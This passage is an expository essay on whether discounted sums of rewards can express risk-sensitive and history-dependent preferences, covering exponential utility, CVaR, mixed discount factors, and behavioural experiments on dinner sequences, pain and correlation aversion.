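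The paper also allows multipliers above 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) derived similar forms but excluded such multipliers, because they assumed that utility is bounded over every conceivable sequence. A step with a multiplier above 1 could repeat forever and break that bound. The paper allows such a step if endless repetition has zero probability and the expected utility still exists.

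The variable discount matters less if the designer cares only about the best policy. The paper proves that there is always a reward with a fixed discount factor γ below 1 whose optimal values match the true ones. Let U(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and let V(s) be the best utility available from state s. The reward U(s, a) − γ × expected V(next state) then has these optimal values. But this reward can misjudge suboptimal policies, and the designer must solve the original problem before she can write the reward down.

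### Exponential utility without memory

Exponential utility of an undiscounted return has exactly this form. Let r be what the first step contributes to the return and w what the remaining steps contribute. Then

1 − e^(−α(r + w)) = [1 − e^(−αr)] + e^(−αr) × [1 − e^(−αw)].

Each step adds 1 − e^(−αr) and multiplies the utility of everything after it by e^(−αr). The agent needs no record of what it has already collected. The numbers below use α = 0.1.

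| Outcome of the step | Amount added | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of 10 | −1.72 | 2.72 |

Two gains are worth 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.86, so the all-or-nothing coin is worth 0.43. The offsetting coin always brings exactly one gain and is worth 0.63. Two losses are worth −1.72 + 2.72 × (−1.72) = −6.39, nearly four times as bad as one. An agent with this objective would therefore rather suffer exactly one loss, worth −1.72, than face an even chance of two losses or none, worth −3.19.

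The multiplier for a loss is above 1, but Bowling and colleagues restrict theirs to between 0 and 1, so their theorem does not cover this agent. If every history has the same number of steps, the designer can easily avoid the restriction by adding 10 to the reward for each step. A loss of 10 then becomes 0, and its multiplier becomes 1. This raises every total by the same amount, which does not change the ranking under exponential utility. If the number of steps varies, this method fails because adding 10 to each step favours longer histories.

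An agent that avoids memory in this way will not become more careful after a first loss, although the farmer who has already lost one harvest needs to. After a loss of 10, the agent multiplies the difference between any two later options by 2.72, so its preference between them stays the same. It will still avoid arrangements in which losses tend to occur together.

### Which other objectives need no memory

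*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) identifies which objectives an agent can optimise exactly by dynamic programming on the original state, in problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Among objectives that vary continuously with the distribution of returns, only the mean and exponential utilities qualify, along with objectives that rank returns the same way. This holds even if the agent tracks the whole probability distribution of its future returns, as in distributional reinforcement learning.

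Their proof requires the independence axiom and that adding the same amount to every possible return never reverses a preference. The second requirement is needed because an agent without memory cannot let its choice depend on what it has already collected. Maximizing the expected value of a utility function f meets it only if, for every c, f(x + c) equals a positive multiple of f(x) plus a constant. Among continuous increasing functions, only straight lines and exponentials have that property. The square root does not, so a person who uses it has to remember how the first period went.

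Exponential utility loses the property once rewards are discounted, and the state must then include the time step. Marthe and colleagues mention a 1987 method by Chung and Sobel that uses a different exponential function at each step. If the agent starts with a coefficient of α = 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, it should use a coefficient of about 0.035 ten steps later.

For most other objectives, the agent needs to remember something about its past rewards. Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, and Bäuerle and Rieder in 2014, added the running total of rewards to the state. Marthe and colleagues say that the resulting algorithms need much more computation in practice. Tracking the total lets the agent maximise the probability that the return exceeds a threshold, which is one of the objectives Ávila Pires and colleagues list. This objective might suit a designer who regards any return below the threshold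 as ruin. The agent then has to record only how much more return it needs, rescaled at each step for discounting.

### Objectives that also need a target

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the need for memory with an agent that ranks policies by the mean of their return minus λ times its variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose both first rewards are equally likely. If the agent always chooses 1, its return has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of its first reward, its return is exactly 1. The second policy is better when λ is above 2, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward.

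Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and say that adding to the state overcomes it. In this example it does, since the designer can reward the agent for choosing the opposite of the recorded first reward. But a variance penalty can also violate independence by ranking a mixture below both of its parts, which no expected sum of rewards can do, however much of the past the state records. With λ = 1, a sure 10 scores 10 and a sure 0 scores 0, but an even chance of the two has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20.

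A sum can still pick out the best policy. If b is the mean return of the policy that is best under the variance penalty, that policy also maximises the expected value of (1 + 2λb)G − λG², where G is the return. This is because the square of the mean is the maximum of 2b × mean − b² over b. With λ = 3 and b = 1, returns of 0, 1 and 2 score 0, 4 and 2, so the agent aims for a return of 1. But the designer needs to know b to write this reward, and b depends on the environment.

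The formula for CVaR also contains a number that the designer has to choose. For returns, that number is a target, and the formula subtracts from the target a multiple of the average shortfall below it. For any fixed target, this is an expected utility of the return, so the agent can maximise it by dynamic programming once the state includes the running total. The designer repeats the calculation for different targets and keeps the best result.

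The target also stops the agent from abandoning its plan. The farmer who judged her options by CVaR at 5% planned to keep her herd in a drought but sold it when the drought came. Her best target before the season is 0. In a drought, selling the herd would leave her 30 below the target, and keeping it would leave her 10 below on average, because she has a 10% chance of losing 100. If she remembers her target, she keeps the herd as planned. This means she still acts on her earlier view of which cases count as the worst, even though a 10% chance of losing 100 may now look too high to her.

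### Recording a risk level

A running total can take any value, and Godbout and Durand (2025) report in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that researchers consider methods that rely on it inefficient in practice. In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed recording the agent's current risk level instead. This level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to approximate with a grid, and a single calculation was supposed to give the best policy for every initial level. Many later methods built on this proposal until Hau and colleagues published counterexamples in 2023.

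The method treats CVaR at level α as the lowest mean return that an opponent could cause by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if she can multiply each probability by at most 1/α. She can make these changes one step at a time. If the initial level is 50% and she doubles the probability of some next state, she can make no further changes from that state, so the risk level there becomes 100% and only the mean matters. If she leaves the probability alone, the level stays at 50%.

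A small example shows how this can go wrong. An agent is equally likely to go left or right. It receives 7 on the right, while on the left it chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0. Its objective is CVaR at 50%, the average of the worst half of outcomes. If it chooses the sure 4, the worst half are all 4s, so the true value is 4. If it gambles, the worst half is split equally between 0s and 7s, so the true value is 3.5.

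The step-by-step method gives a different answer. With these numbers, the opponent's new probability of going left equals the risk level on the left.

| Risk level on the left | Value of the sure 4 | Value of the gamble | Value at the start, using the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 83.3% | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The opponent does the most damage by sending the agent left 83.3% of the time, so the method gives a value of 4.5, which no policy achieves. The method is wrong because it lets the agent switch to the gamble if the opponent sends it left more often. In reality, the agent has to choose a policy first, and the worst cases depend on that policy.

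Godbout and Durand prove that the value computed for a policy of this kind is never below its true CVaR. The two are equal only if one can assign risk levels to histories in a way that fits both the worst cases and the policy's choices. This is always possible for a policy that ignores the risk level, but not for every policy that responds to it. They also prove that, in general, one policy cannot work for every level. In one example from Hau and colleagues, agents with initial levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with a current level of 50%, but each has a different best action there. Godbout and Durand, who consider only deterministic policies, recommend training a separate policy for each initial level.

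### Adding objectives with different discounts

Rewards may need to depend on the past even if every objective is an ordinary discounted sum. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that either works or plays each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, while work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums.

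| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent makes the same calculation each day, it will keep putting off work and play forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that the individual and combined preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, that the agent keeps to its plans, and that the indifference condition of Harsanyi's theorem holds. The combined value must then be a weighted sum of the individual values. If the weights stay the same from one step to the next, the combined discount factor has to equal each individual discount factor, which is impossible when they differ.

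The solution is to let the weights change. After one day, the weight on play should fall to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The state needs only one extra number per objective, not the whole history. If the discount factors are constant, adding the current time to the state is enough.

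A designer who worries about disasters could easily face this problem. Suppose she uses a discount factor of 0.9 for collecting cans but 0.999 for avoiding disasters, because she wants distant disasters to count. After 20 steps, safety should weigh about eight times as much relative to cans as it did at the start. An agent without the extra record would apply the initial weights at every step and keep putting off becoming more cautious.

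Pitis doubts that an agent should follow its first day's preferences forever. He proposes gradually reducing the influence of past preferences, which makes the agent slightly less consistent. In a variant of the example, the agent slowly comes to value playing once every ten days. If the influence of past preferences shrinks by 2% per step, the agent plays once, works for 50 days and then starts playing every ten days. Judged by the first day's preferences, this is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for playing for one day and then working forever.

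### What each side means by "express"

Skalse and Abate hold the states and actions fixed and require a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Under these conditions, no discounted sum of Markov rewards expresses the square root of a return. Bowling and colleagues let the reward depend on anything the designer observes, including a record of the past, which allows a sum to express the square root exactly. The theorems do not conflict because they make different assumptions about what the reward can depend on.

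No amount of memory lets a sum of rewards express preferences that violate the expected-utility axioms, so memory does not help a designer who caps the probability of disaster. For preferences that satisfy the axioms, the difficulty depends on how much the state has to record. The farmer needs to remember only one harvest, so that case is a weak objection to using a sum. A preference that depends on every detail of a long history is a stronger objection, because an agent may never learn to act on it.

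The choice of what to include in the state also matters in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a person's rewards from her choices. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* warns that the inferred rewards may be inadequate unless her preferences are additive. If the state leaves out the first period, the program has to assign a single value to a good second period. But for the person with the square root, that value is 3 after a bad first period and 1.2 after a good one.

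## Whether people's preferences over sequences really reject additivity

Adding a record of the past to the state is useful only if somebody's preferences depend on the past. Psychologists and economists have looked for such preferences by asking people to choose between sequences of dinners, wages, weekends and pains with certain outcomes. Most people's choices in these experiments don't fit the usual discounted sum. But some of the results are evidence only against impatience, the preference for having good things sooner. Additivity does not require impatience, because the weights in a sum can grow over time instead of shrinking.

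### Saving the best for last

Loewenstein and Prelec asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between dinner at a fancy French restaurant and dinner at a local Greek one, and 86% chose the French. Those who chose the French then had to schedule both dinners, one in a month and the other in two months, and 57% of them put the Greek dinner first.

Choosing to have the Greek dinner before the French one is compatible with a weighted sum. Suppose the French dinner is worth 10, the Greek dinner is worth 4, and the weights are 1 for the first month and 1.1 for the second. French first is then worth 10 + 4.4 = 14.4, and Greek first is worth 4 + 11 = 15. The choice rules out only a discount factor below 1.

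The same is true of preferences about headaches in a study by Gretchen Chapman (2000), which Frederick and colleagues describe. Chapman offered people hypothetical sequences of headaches with equal total pain, lasting from an hour to 20 years. For every duration, between 82% and 92% preferred the pain to lessen over time. Somebody who gives later periods more weight would want the worst pain first, whereas an impatient person would put it off.

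Wages are a less direct test. *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?* (Loewenstein and Sicherman, 1991) presented survey evidence that most people prefer a rising wage to a flat or declining one for the same job. In one pair of profiles with equal totals, the wage rose from $23,000 to $27,000 in one and fell from $27,000 to $23,000 in the other. At 5% interest, a worker on the falling wage could save the early surplus, match the rising wage every year and have about $1,080 left over after the fifth payment. Loewenstein and Sicherman explained this advantage to respondents, who still preferred the rising wage.

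But a wage is not consumption, and someone who can save could turn either wage profile into many patterns of spending. Her choice of profile therefore does not show how she would trade consumption between periods, and it violates neither consumption independence nor utility independence. Frederick and colleagues suggest that respondents may have doubted their own self-control or felt uneasy about what a declining wage signified.

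### A later dinner that both options share

An experimenter can test consumption independence by asking which of two sequences people prefer, changing something the sequences share, and asking again. Loewenstein and Prelec did this with 51 visitors to a Chicago science museum, who had to plan their next five Saturday nights. In every option they ate at home on the second and fourth weekends.

| Option | Weekend 1 | Weekend 3 | Weekend 5 | Preferred by |
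|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | Home | Home | 12% |
| B | Home | French | Home | 88% |
| C | French | Home | Lobster | 51% |
| D | Home | French | Lobster | 49% |

Options C and D are options A and B with a lobster dinner added at the end. Under consumption independence, anybody who prefers B to A must also prefer D to C. Frederick and colleagues reverse the last two percentages, but either way more than a third of the visitors must have chosen both B and C. An earlier version with three weekends and 37 Yale undergraduates gave a similar result. Most students chose to postpone the French dinner when it was the only one, but 54% chose to have it at once when a lobster dinner would follow.

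These choices conflict with any fixed set of weights on the weekends, whether the weights grow or shrink. The extra weekends at home also rule out the simplest repair, adding a term for each change from one weekend to the next. The fifth weekend follows a dinner at home in every option, so the lobster would add the same amount to C as to D. For a reward function to express these preferences, the state has to include history from before last weekend, for example by counting the weeks since the last fancy meal.

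Preferences over health may also link periods. In *Time preference, the discounted utility model and health*, Bleichrodt and Gafni (1996) imagine a patient who faces one period of mediocre health and one of good health, followed by a third period. If her health will be good in the third period, she may want to get the mediocre period over with first. If it will be poor, she may want the good period first, because a gradual decline is easier to cope with. Her preferred order for the first two periods then depends on the third, which violates consumption independence. Bleichrodt and Gafni present this preference as conceivable, not as an experimental finding.

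### A model of improvement and spread

Loewenstein and Prelec explain the restaurant choices by two motives, a liking for improvement and a liking for good things to be spread evenly. Their model compares each sequence with a level one that has the same total utility. After each period t, let d_t be the utility that the level sequence would have delivered so far, minus the utility that the actual sequence has delivered. A positive d_t means that more than an even share is still to come. The value of the sequence is

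Σu_t + β Σd_t + σ Σ|d_t|.

A positive β represents a liking for improvement, and a negative σ represents a liking for even spread.

Suppose dinner at home is worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2. The last column below uses β = 0.1 and σ = −0.2.

| Three weekends | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | 1 − β + σ | 0.70 |
| Home, French, home | 1 + 0.67σ | 0.87 |
| French, home, lobster | 3 + β + σ | 2.90 |
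| Home, French, lobster | 3 + 2β + 2σ | 2.80 |

Like many of the respondents, this person postpones the French dinner when it is the only restaurant dinner but has it first when a lobster dinner will follow.

If σ is zero, the model is still a weighted sum, with weights 1 − β, 1 and 1 + β for three periods. So only the spread term makes a person's preferences non-additive, however strongly she likes improvement.

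To estimate the two motives, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 52 museum visitors to rate 30 sequences of five weekends on a scale from 1 to 10. Each sequence contained one very enjoyable weekend, two moderately enjoyable ones and two boring ones. The estimated β was positive for 77% of the visitors, and σ was negative for 67%. The average correlation between the model's predictions and a person's ratings was 0.52, compared with 0.38 for a discounted sum that could give later weekends more weight and 0.08 for one that could not. Dropping the assumption of impatience therefore improved the fit more than dropping additivity did, and the model's extra parameter may account for part of the second improvement.

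The average estimates were β = 0.28 and σ = −0.13. At these values, postponing the French dinner adds 0.32 when there is no lobster dinner and 0.15 when the lobster dinner follows. Including the lobster dinner in both options therefore weakens the preference for postponing but does not reverse it. This is compatible with a fall from 88% to about half if people differ, but the estimates suggest that the typical person cares less about spread than a reversal requires.

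A second study tested independence more directly. Another 57 visitors rated two sets of sequences, and Loewenstein and Prelec checked how replacing one boring weekend with a very enjoyable one affected the rankings. If each weekend contributes separately to a sequence's value, making the same replacement in several sequences should leave their order unchanged. In 29 of 36 comparisons, the average rank moved in the direction that a preference for spreading good weekends evenly predicts. The interaction between the replaced weekend and the others was statistically significant for every position except the first.

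The instructions in both studies described the weekends by how pleasurable they were and asked people to think of their own examples. Respondents who followed the instructions were comparing patterns of enjoyment, so the second study is also weak evidence against utility independence. But they may have imagined particular activities and assumed that a third exciting weekend in a row would be less exciting. In that case, the results would count only against consumption independence.

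Rao (2011), in *New paradoxes in intertemporal choice*, found violations that this model does not fully explain. Of 90 undergraduates, 77% preferred ¥1 million now to ¥5 million in ten years. When both options also included a loss of ¥2 million in one year, 71% preferred to wait for the ¥5 million. The respondents may have wanted to avoid a net loss. Rao also offered 93 postgraduates five apples now or eight in a week, and 66% chose the five. When both options also included losing six apples tomorrow, 84% chose the eight.

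A preference for improvement could explain both results, because the shared loss turns waiting into an improving sequence. Rao therefore tried shared amounts that should not have had this effect. Among 118 students, 72% preferred the ¥1 million now when there was no shared amount. When both options also included a gain of ¥6 million in one year, taking the money now became an improving sequence, yet only 48% took it. With a shared loss of ¥2 million in 11 years, 50% took it. The choices were hypothetical and every participant received the same ¥5, but the results suggest that one can reject consumption independence without accepting Loewenstein and Prelec's explanation.

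### Pain measured moment by moment

To test utility independence properly, an experimenter needs to know how good or bad each period is before asking about the whole sequence. Varey and Kahneman (1992) showed people series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made every five minutes by someone going through an unpleasant experience such as loud drilling. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less aversive than 2, 5, 8, as Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) report in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*.

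The longer series contains everything in the shorter one plus five more minutes of discomfort. Its total is 19 instead of 15, and discounting cannot make it the smaller total as long as later discomfort counts at all. Since the numbers already measured discomfort, this judgment violates utility independence. People's judgments are close to an average of the worst and final ratings, which is 8 for the short series and 6 for the long one. Across the episodes that Varey and Kahneman tested, an unweighted combination of these two ratings accounted for 94% of the variance in people's judgments, and adding duration accounted for only another 3%.

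Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to about 15 °C, which most of them still found unpleasant. The experimenters varied the order of the trials. When offered a choice of which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose the longer one.

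The students also used a dial to report their discomfort throughout. At 60 seconds the average reading was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the first minute was about equally bad in both. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly between the two trials. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial, so reporting discomfort does not explain the result.

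These choices violate not only additivity but also temporal monotonicity, which Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) describe as the principle that adding moments of misery must make an experience worse. Every sum with positive weights satisfies this principle, but so do other rules, such as total discomfort plus the discomfort of the worst moment. That rule gives the series 2, 5, 8 a score of 23 and the series 2, 5, 8, 4 a score of 27. A person can therefore reject the students' choice without accepting additivity.

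### Putting the pattern into each period's utility

A defender of the discounted sum can reply that experimenters have left things out of each period's utility. People look forward to a good dinner, remember it and compare it with other dinners. If these effects count toward utility in the periods when people experience them, the sum may still be correct.

Anticipation and memory are the easiest to include. In Loewenstein and Prelec's accounting, an event on the fourth of five days brings three days of anticipation and one of recollection. Suppose each day of anticipation adds 10% of the event's own utility and each day of recollection adds 5%. An event worth 10 is then worth 13.5 on the fourth day but only 12 on the first, so people will tend to put good things late. The amount added does not depend on the other events, so the total is still a sum with adjusted weights, and both independence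 conditions hold. Additivity can therefore accommodate the choices about the headaches and the Greek dinner. This accounting does not explain the restaurant choices with the lobster, because the extra pleasure of looking forward to the French dinner for two weeks would be the same whether or not a lobster dinner followed.

The defender can explain those choices with contrast or satiation. Suppose the French dinner is worth 10, postponing it adds 1 through anticipation, and the lobster is worth 15 after four weeks without a fancy meal and 13 after two. The four options are then worth 10, 11, 25 and 24. The person chooses B and C, and her total is still a sum of what she enjoys each weekend. Like the diner who tires of Italian food, she violates only consumption independence.

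Economists have built several models of this kind. Frederick and colleagues describe habit-formation models in which the utility of consumption depends on a stock of past consumption, z, as well as on consumption now. In the versions by Robert Pollak (1970) and by Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal (1973), the stock follows the rule

next z = γ × (z + current consumption),

where γ here sets how slowly the habit fades. Other models measure consumption against a reference point, which may depend on the past, and count falling short of it as worse than exceeding it by the same amount is good. For a reinforcement learner, either model amounts to adding a small record to the state.

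Whether such a repair can be tested depends on how tightly it restricts the record. With no restriction, a defender of additivity can set the utility of every period except the last to zero and let the last period's utility equal the value of the whole sequence. Any ranking that has a numerical representation can then be written as a sum. This is the riskless counterpart of building rewards from changes in the utility of a history, and no choice could refute it. A habit model, however, implies that if two histories leave a person with the same z, she must make the same choices afterwards, which an experimenter could test.

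The defence is also harder to apply to the cold-water study, because the students reported their discomfort as it happened. If the warmer water felt better by contrast with the colder water, the dial readings already included that relief. The readings still showed discomfort during the last 30 seconds, so the trial that most students chose involved more total discomfort. A defender could count the better memory as a later benefit, but Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students chose the long trial because they disliked its memory less, not because they were accepting extra pain to obtain a better memory. Redefining utility therefore largely fails to preserve additivity in this experiment, although it can do so where nobody has measured enjoyment.

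### How the question is put

The Harvard students who preferred French food first chose whether to have the French dinner in one month or in two. Only 20% chose to wait. When they scheduled both the French and Greek dinners, 57% put the French one second. Loewenstein and Prelec found the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home, which most people would have eaten on the other night anyway.

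They present this as evidence against discounted utility, and no fixed weights can fit both answers. But when the alternative is dinner at home, the two questions describe practically the same options. A non-additive ranking of sequences cannot fit both answers either, because it must rank the same options the same way however they are described. The students' answers depended on whether the question reminded them that they were choosing a sequence.

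The interval between events had a similar effect. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% put the aunt first if the pair started now, and 83% did if it started in 26 weeks. But when one visit was this weekend and the other 26 weeks later, only 52% put her first. Loewenstein and Prelec argue that no set of weights produces this pattern. If people would see the aunt first on any two consecutive weekends, their weights must rise from each weekend to the next through week 26, so they should see her first here too. Only the people who switched contradict rising weights, and at least 10 of the 48 switched after putting the aunt first in both consecutive pairs.

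Deadlines can also change the choice. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 101 visitors when they would use two coupons for expensive dinners. Without a deadline, the median visitor planned the second dinner for eight weeks away. With a two-year deadline, the median was 26 weeks. A deadline only removes options, so it should not make anyone with a settled ranking choose a later date. It may have suggested a period over which to spread the dinners. This supports the idea that people like to spread events out, but it also means an experimenter can change what they count as well spread.

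The preference for improvement may depend just as much on the method. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, used allocation and pricing tasks instead of choices between ready-made sequences and found no evidence that people prefer improvement. They propose that different procedures bring out different considerations, some favouring the present, some the future and some neither. It is therefore unsafe to treat a single β from one experiment as a person's attitude to time, but this does not show that preferences satisfy consumption independence.

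Some recent theory builds the description of the options into the valuation. Wang (2025), in *An Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, assumes that people have limited attention, which they divide among the rewards in a sequence. The value of a sequence is Σw_t u_t, where

w_t = d_t e^(u_t/λ) / Σ_k d_k e^(u_k/λ).

Here d_t is the ordinary discount factor for period t, and λ controls how strongly large rewards attract attention. The formula is a weighted sum whose weights each depend on every reward, so it violates both independence conditions. For example, if every d_t is 1 and λ is 10, a single reward with a utility of 10 is worth 10 on its own. If the description adds a second period with a reward of zero, the weight on the first falls to 0.73 and the sequence is worth 7.3.

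Wang uses this to explain the hidden-zero effect, in which people are less likely to choose £100 today when told explicitly that they will receive £0 in 25 weeks. The model may describe attention well, but it would be an odd guide to what an agent should pursue, because mentioning the £0 does not make the £100 less useful.

### Whether the rejection is a mistake

Frederick and colleagues argue that the standard departures from discounted utility are not just careless mistakes, which a designer might reasonably ignore. For example, some people want a French dinner later, but sooner if they will also have a lobster dinner. They do not think they have made a mistake when somebody points out the pattern, and the researchers see no compelling logical reason to think they have. By contrast, people who commit the conjunction fallacy, judging it more likely that a woman is a feminist bank teller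 than that she is a bank teller, often see the error when they reflect.

The cold-water choices are the clearest experimental violation of utility independence, but they also have the weakest claim to be reasonable preferences. Kahneman and colleagues call them a mistake, and doubt that anyone would keep a hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. One student, comparing the two durations, muttered that his choice did not seem to make much sense. Most of the students also said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which their own dial readings contradicted. The restaurant choices are easy to defend, but they don't violate utility independence if satiation explains them.

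The philosopher David Velleman gives a reason to reject utility independence that does not rely on experiments. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), he compares a life that begins in misery and rises to happiness with one that begins happily and declines, with equal total momentary well-being in each. Most people would think the rising life better. Velleman holds that this is because later events can change what earlier ones contribute to a life, and not only because improvement is good in itself. In one of his cases, ten years of a troubled marriage end in divorce and a happy second marriage. In another, the couple learn from their troubles and become happy together. On his view, the troubled years contribute more to the second life because the couple learned from them, even if each year is equally pleasant in both cases.

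A defender of additivity may suspect that we don't hold momentary well-being equal when we imagine these lives. The couple who stay together can look back on their early years with satisfaction, and someone whose life is declining may dread what comes next. If we include those feelings without noticing, the rising life contains more well-being. Velleman claims that the rising life would be better even without them. Experiments on dinners and weekends cannot settle this, because no participant can check that two patterns feel equally good at every moment.

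The defender could also count the meaning of the troubled years as a benefit in the later ones. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) offers a test for such redescriptions, developed for choice under risk. Two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Applied to sequences, the test would let a lobster dinner after a month at home count as a different outcome from one soon after a French dinner, because satiation is a good reason to care. It would not let £100 today count as a different outcome just because the offer also mentions a zero payment. Additivity then keeps some content, but only because the defender has first decided, on other grounds, which connections between periods are worth caring about.

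Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004) gives another reason to doubt that times are separable. Suppose only one of Ann and Beth can be alive in the second of two periods, and either would have the same well-being. If Ann was alive in the first period, choosing her gives one long life, while choosing Beth gives two short ones. If Beth was alive in the first period, the reverse is true. Anyone who thinks one long life is better than two short ones will want whoever was alive in the first period to continue, so their preference about the second period depends on the first. This argument doesn't apply to a single person whose lifespan is fixed. To reject additivity in that case, one has to think, as Velleman does, that the relations between periods of a life matter apart from how good each period is.

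## Whether people are averse to bad outcomes that come together

The dinners, wages and weekends in those experiments were certain, so the experiments could not show whether people fear bad periods more when they might all come together. A correlation-averse person may still rank sure sequences by a discounted sum, as the person with the square root does. Economists have tested for this aversion by offering people gambles that pay on two dates. Public safety researchers have looked for a similar attitude to bad outcomes that fall on different people rather than on different dates, by asking whether it is worse for many people to die together than separately.

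### Gambles over two dates

An experimenter can isolate correlation aversion by changing how two payments are correlated while keeping the chances of each payment fixed. Suppose a lottery pays €5 or €10 with equal probability today, and again in four weeks. In one version the later payment always matches the first, and in another it is always the other amount. Both versions give a 50% chance of €10 on each date, so a person's patience and dislike of risk on a single date affect both equally. If she values the two versions differently, it must be because of how the payments combine.

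In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016) used a variant of this design with a representative sample of 413 Danish adults. Each person made 40 choices between an offsetting gamble and an all-or-nothing gamble. The offsetting gamble paid a large amount on the first date with probability p and on the second date otherwise. The all-or-nothing gamble paid the large amount on both dates with probability p and a small amount on both dates otherwise. For one group, the large amount was 3,850 kroner and the small amount was 100.

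The probability p rose from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points. The two gambles give each date the same chances only when p is 50%. Almost everybody should prefer the offsetting gamble at low values of p and the all-or-nothing one at high values, so the useful information is the value at which a person switches. Leaving discounting aside, someone with additive utility switches at 50%, however much she dislikes risk on a single date, while a correlation-averse person switches at a higher value.

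Andersen and his co-authors assumed that people maximise the expected value of

(discounted sum of utilities)^(1−η) / (1 − η).

The model is additive if η is 0, and it ranks gambles as the person with the square root does if η is 0.5. They used separate choices about risk on one date and about waiting for sure payments to estimate the curvature of utility and the discount rate at the same time. They estimated η at 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.40. At that value, the switching point for payments of 3,850 and 100 kroner, again without discounting, moves from 50% to about 58%.

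Correlation aversion has a larger effect on what people would pay for certainty. When p is 50%, the all-or-nothing gamble pays an average of 3,950 kroner over the two dates. Someone with the estimated preferences would give up 1,522 kroner of that to remove the risk. She would give up only 910 if she had the same curvature of utility on each date but no correlation aversion.

### Valuing each lottery separately

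Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, wanted a measure that did not depend on a formula for utility. They had 256 students in Rotterdam value each lottery separately in money today, by choosing between it and a list of sure amounts, because comparing the matching and opposite versions directly might exaggerate the difference. The students also valued a third version, in which the two payments were independent.

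On average, the students valued the opposite payments more than the matching ones, by 5.6% to 8.0% of the value of the independent version, depending on the dates. But Rohde and Yu found that only 31–38% of students preferred the independent version to the matching one, while 40–43% valued the two equally and 21–27% preferred the matching one.

The independent version also allows a test of expected utility. Choosing between the matching and opposite versions with a fair coin makes the later payment independent of the first, so the independent lottery is an even mixture of the other two. Its expected utility must therefore be halfway between theirs. Anyone who prefers independent payments to matching ones must then prefer opposite payments to independent ones by the same amount of utility. Between 58% and 68% of the students had different attitudes in the two comparisons, so Rohde and Yu conclude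 that most of them violated expected utility, even if utility isn't assumed to be additive over time.

That conclusion may be too strong. The sure amounts rose in steps of €1, and the average difference between the opposite and matching versions was about €1 or less, so many mildly averse students would have looked neutral. Also, if a student accidentally valued the independent version too highly, she would seem more averse to matching payments and less fond of opposite ones. Students who seemed more averse to matching payments did tend to seem less fond of opposite ones, as such errors would produce. These errors don't create the average preference for opposite payments over matching ones, because that measure uses the value of the independent version only as a scale.

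### Spending a budget

Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2020), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk*, gave each of 103 undergraduates in Singapore 41 budgets of 100 tokens. Students could spend each budget on four assets. Each asset paid out only if a coin toss had a particular result, and only on one date, either one week or nine weeks later. The assets' prices changed from one budget to the next.

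Suppose a student spends 50 tokens on 50 units that pay early if a coin lands heads, at 1 token each, and another 50 tokens on 40 units that pay late if it lands tails, at 1.25 tokens each. Late units that pay on heads cost 0.8 tokens each. If she did not care whether the early and late payments were correlated, 40 of those would suit her just as well and save her 18 tokens. Her choice makes sense if she wants a payment whichever way the coin lands.

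Lanier and his co-authors calculated how much of the budget each student would have had to waste under different assumptions about her preferences. When they assumed indifference to correlation, only 22.3% of the students had wasted 5% or less. That share rose to nearly 80% when they assumed only that a student preferred earlier payments and did not care which side of the coin paid. When they added correlation aversion to those two assumptions, it was still more than 75%.

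The jump from 22.3% to 75% exaggerates how well aversion explains the choices, because the paper's definition of aversion includes indifference as a limiting case and so must fit at least as well as indifference. Comparing 80% with 75% is more informative, since it shows that requiring people to be weakly averse to correlation rules out hardly anyone whose choices made sense.

### Where the experiments disagree

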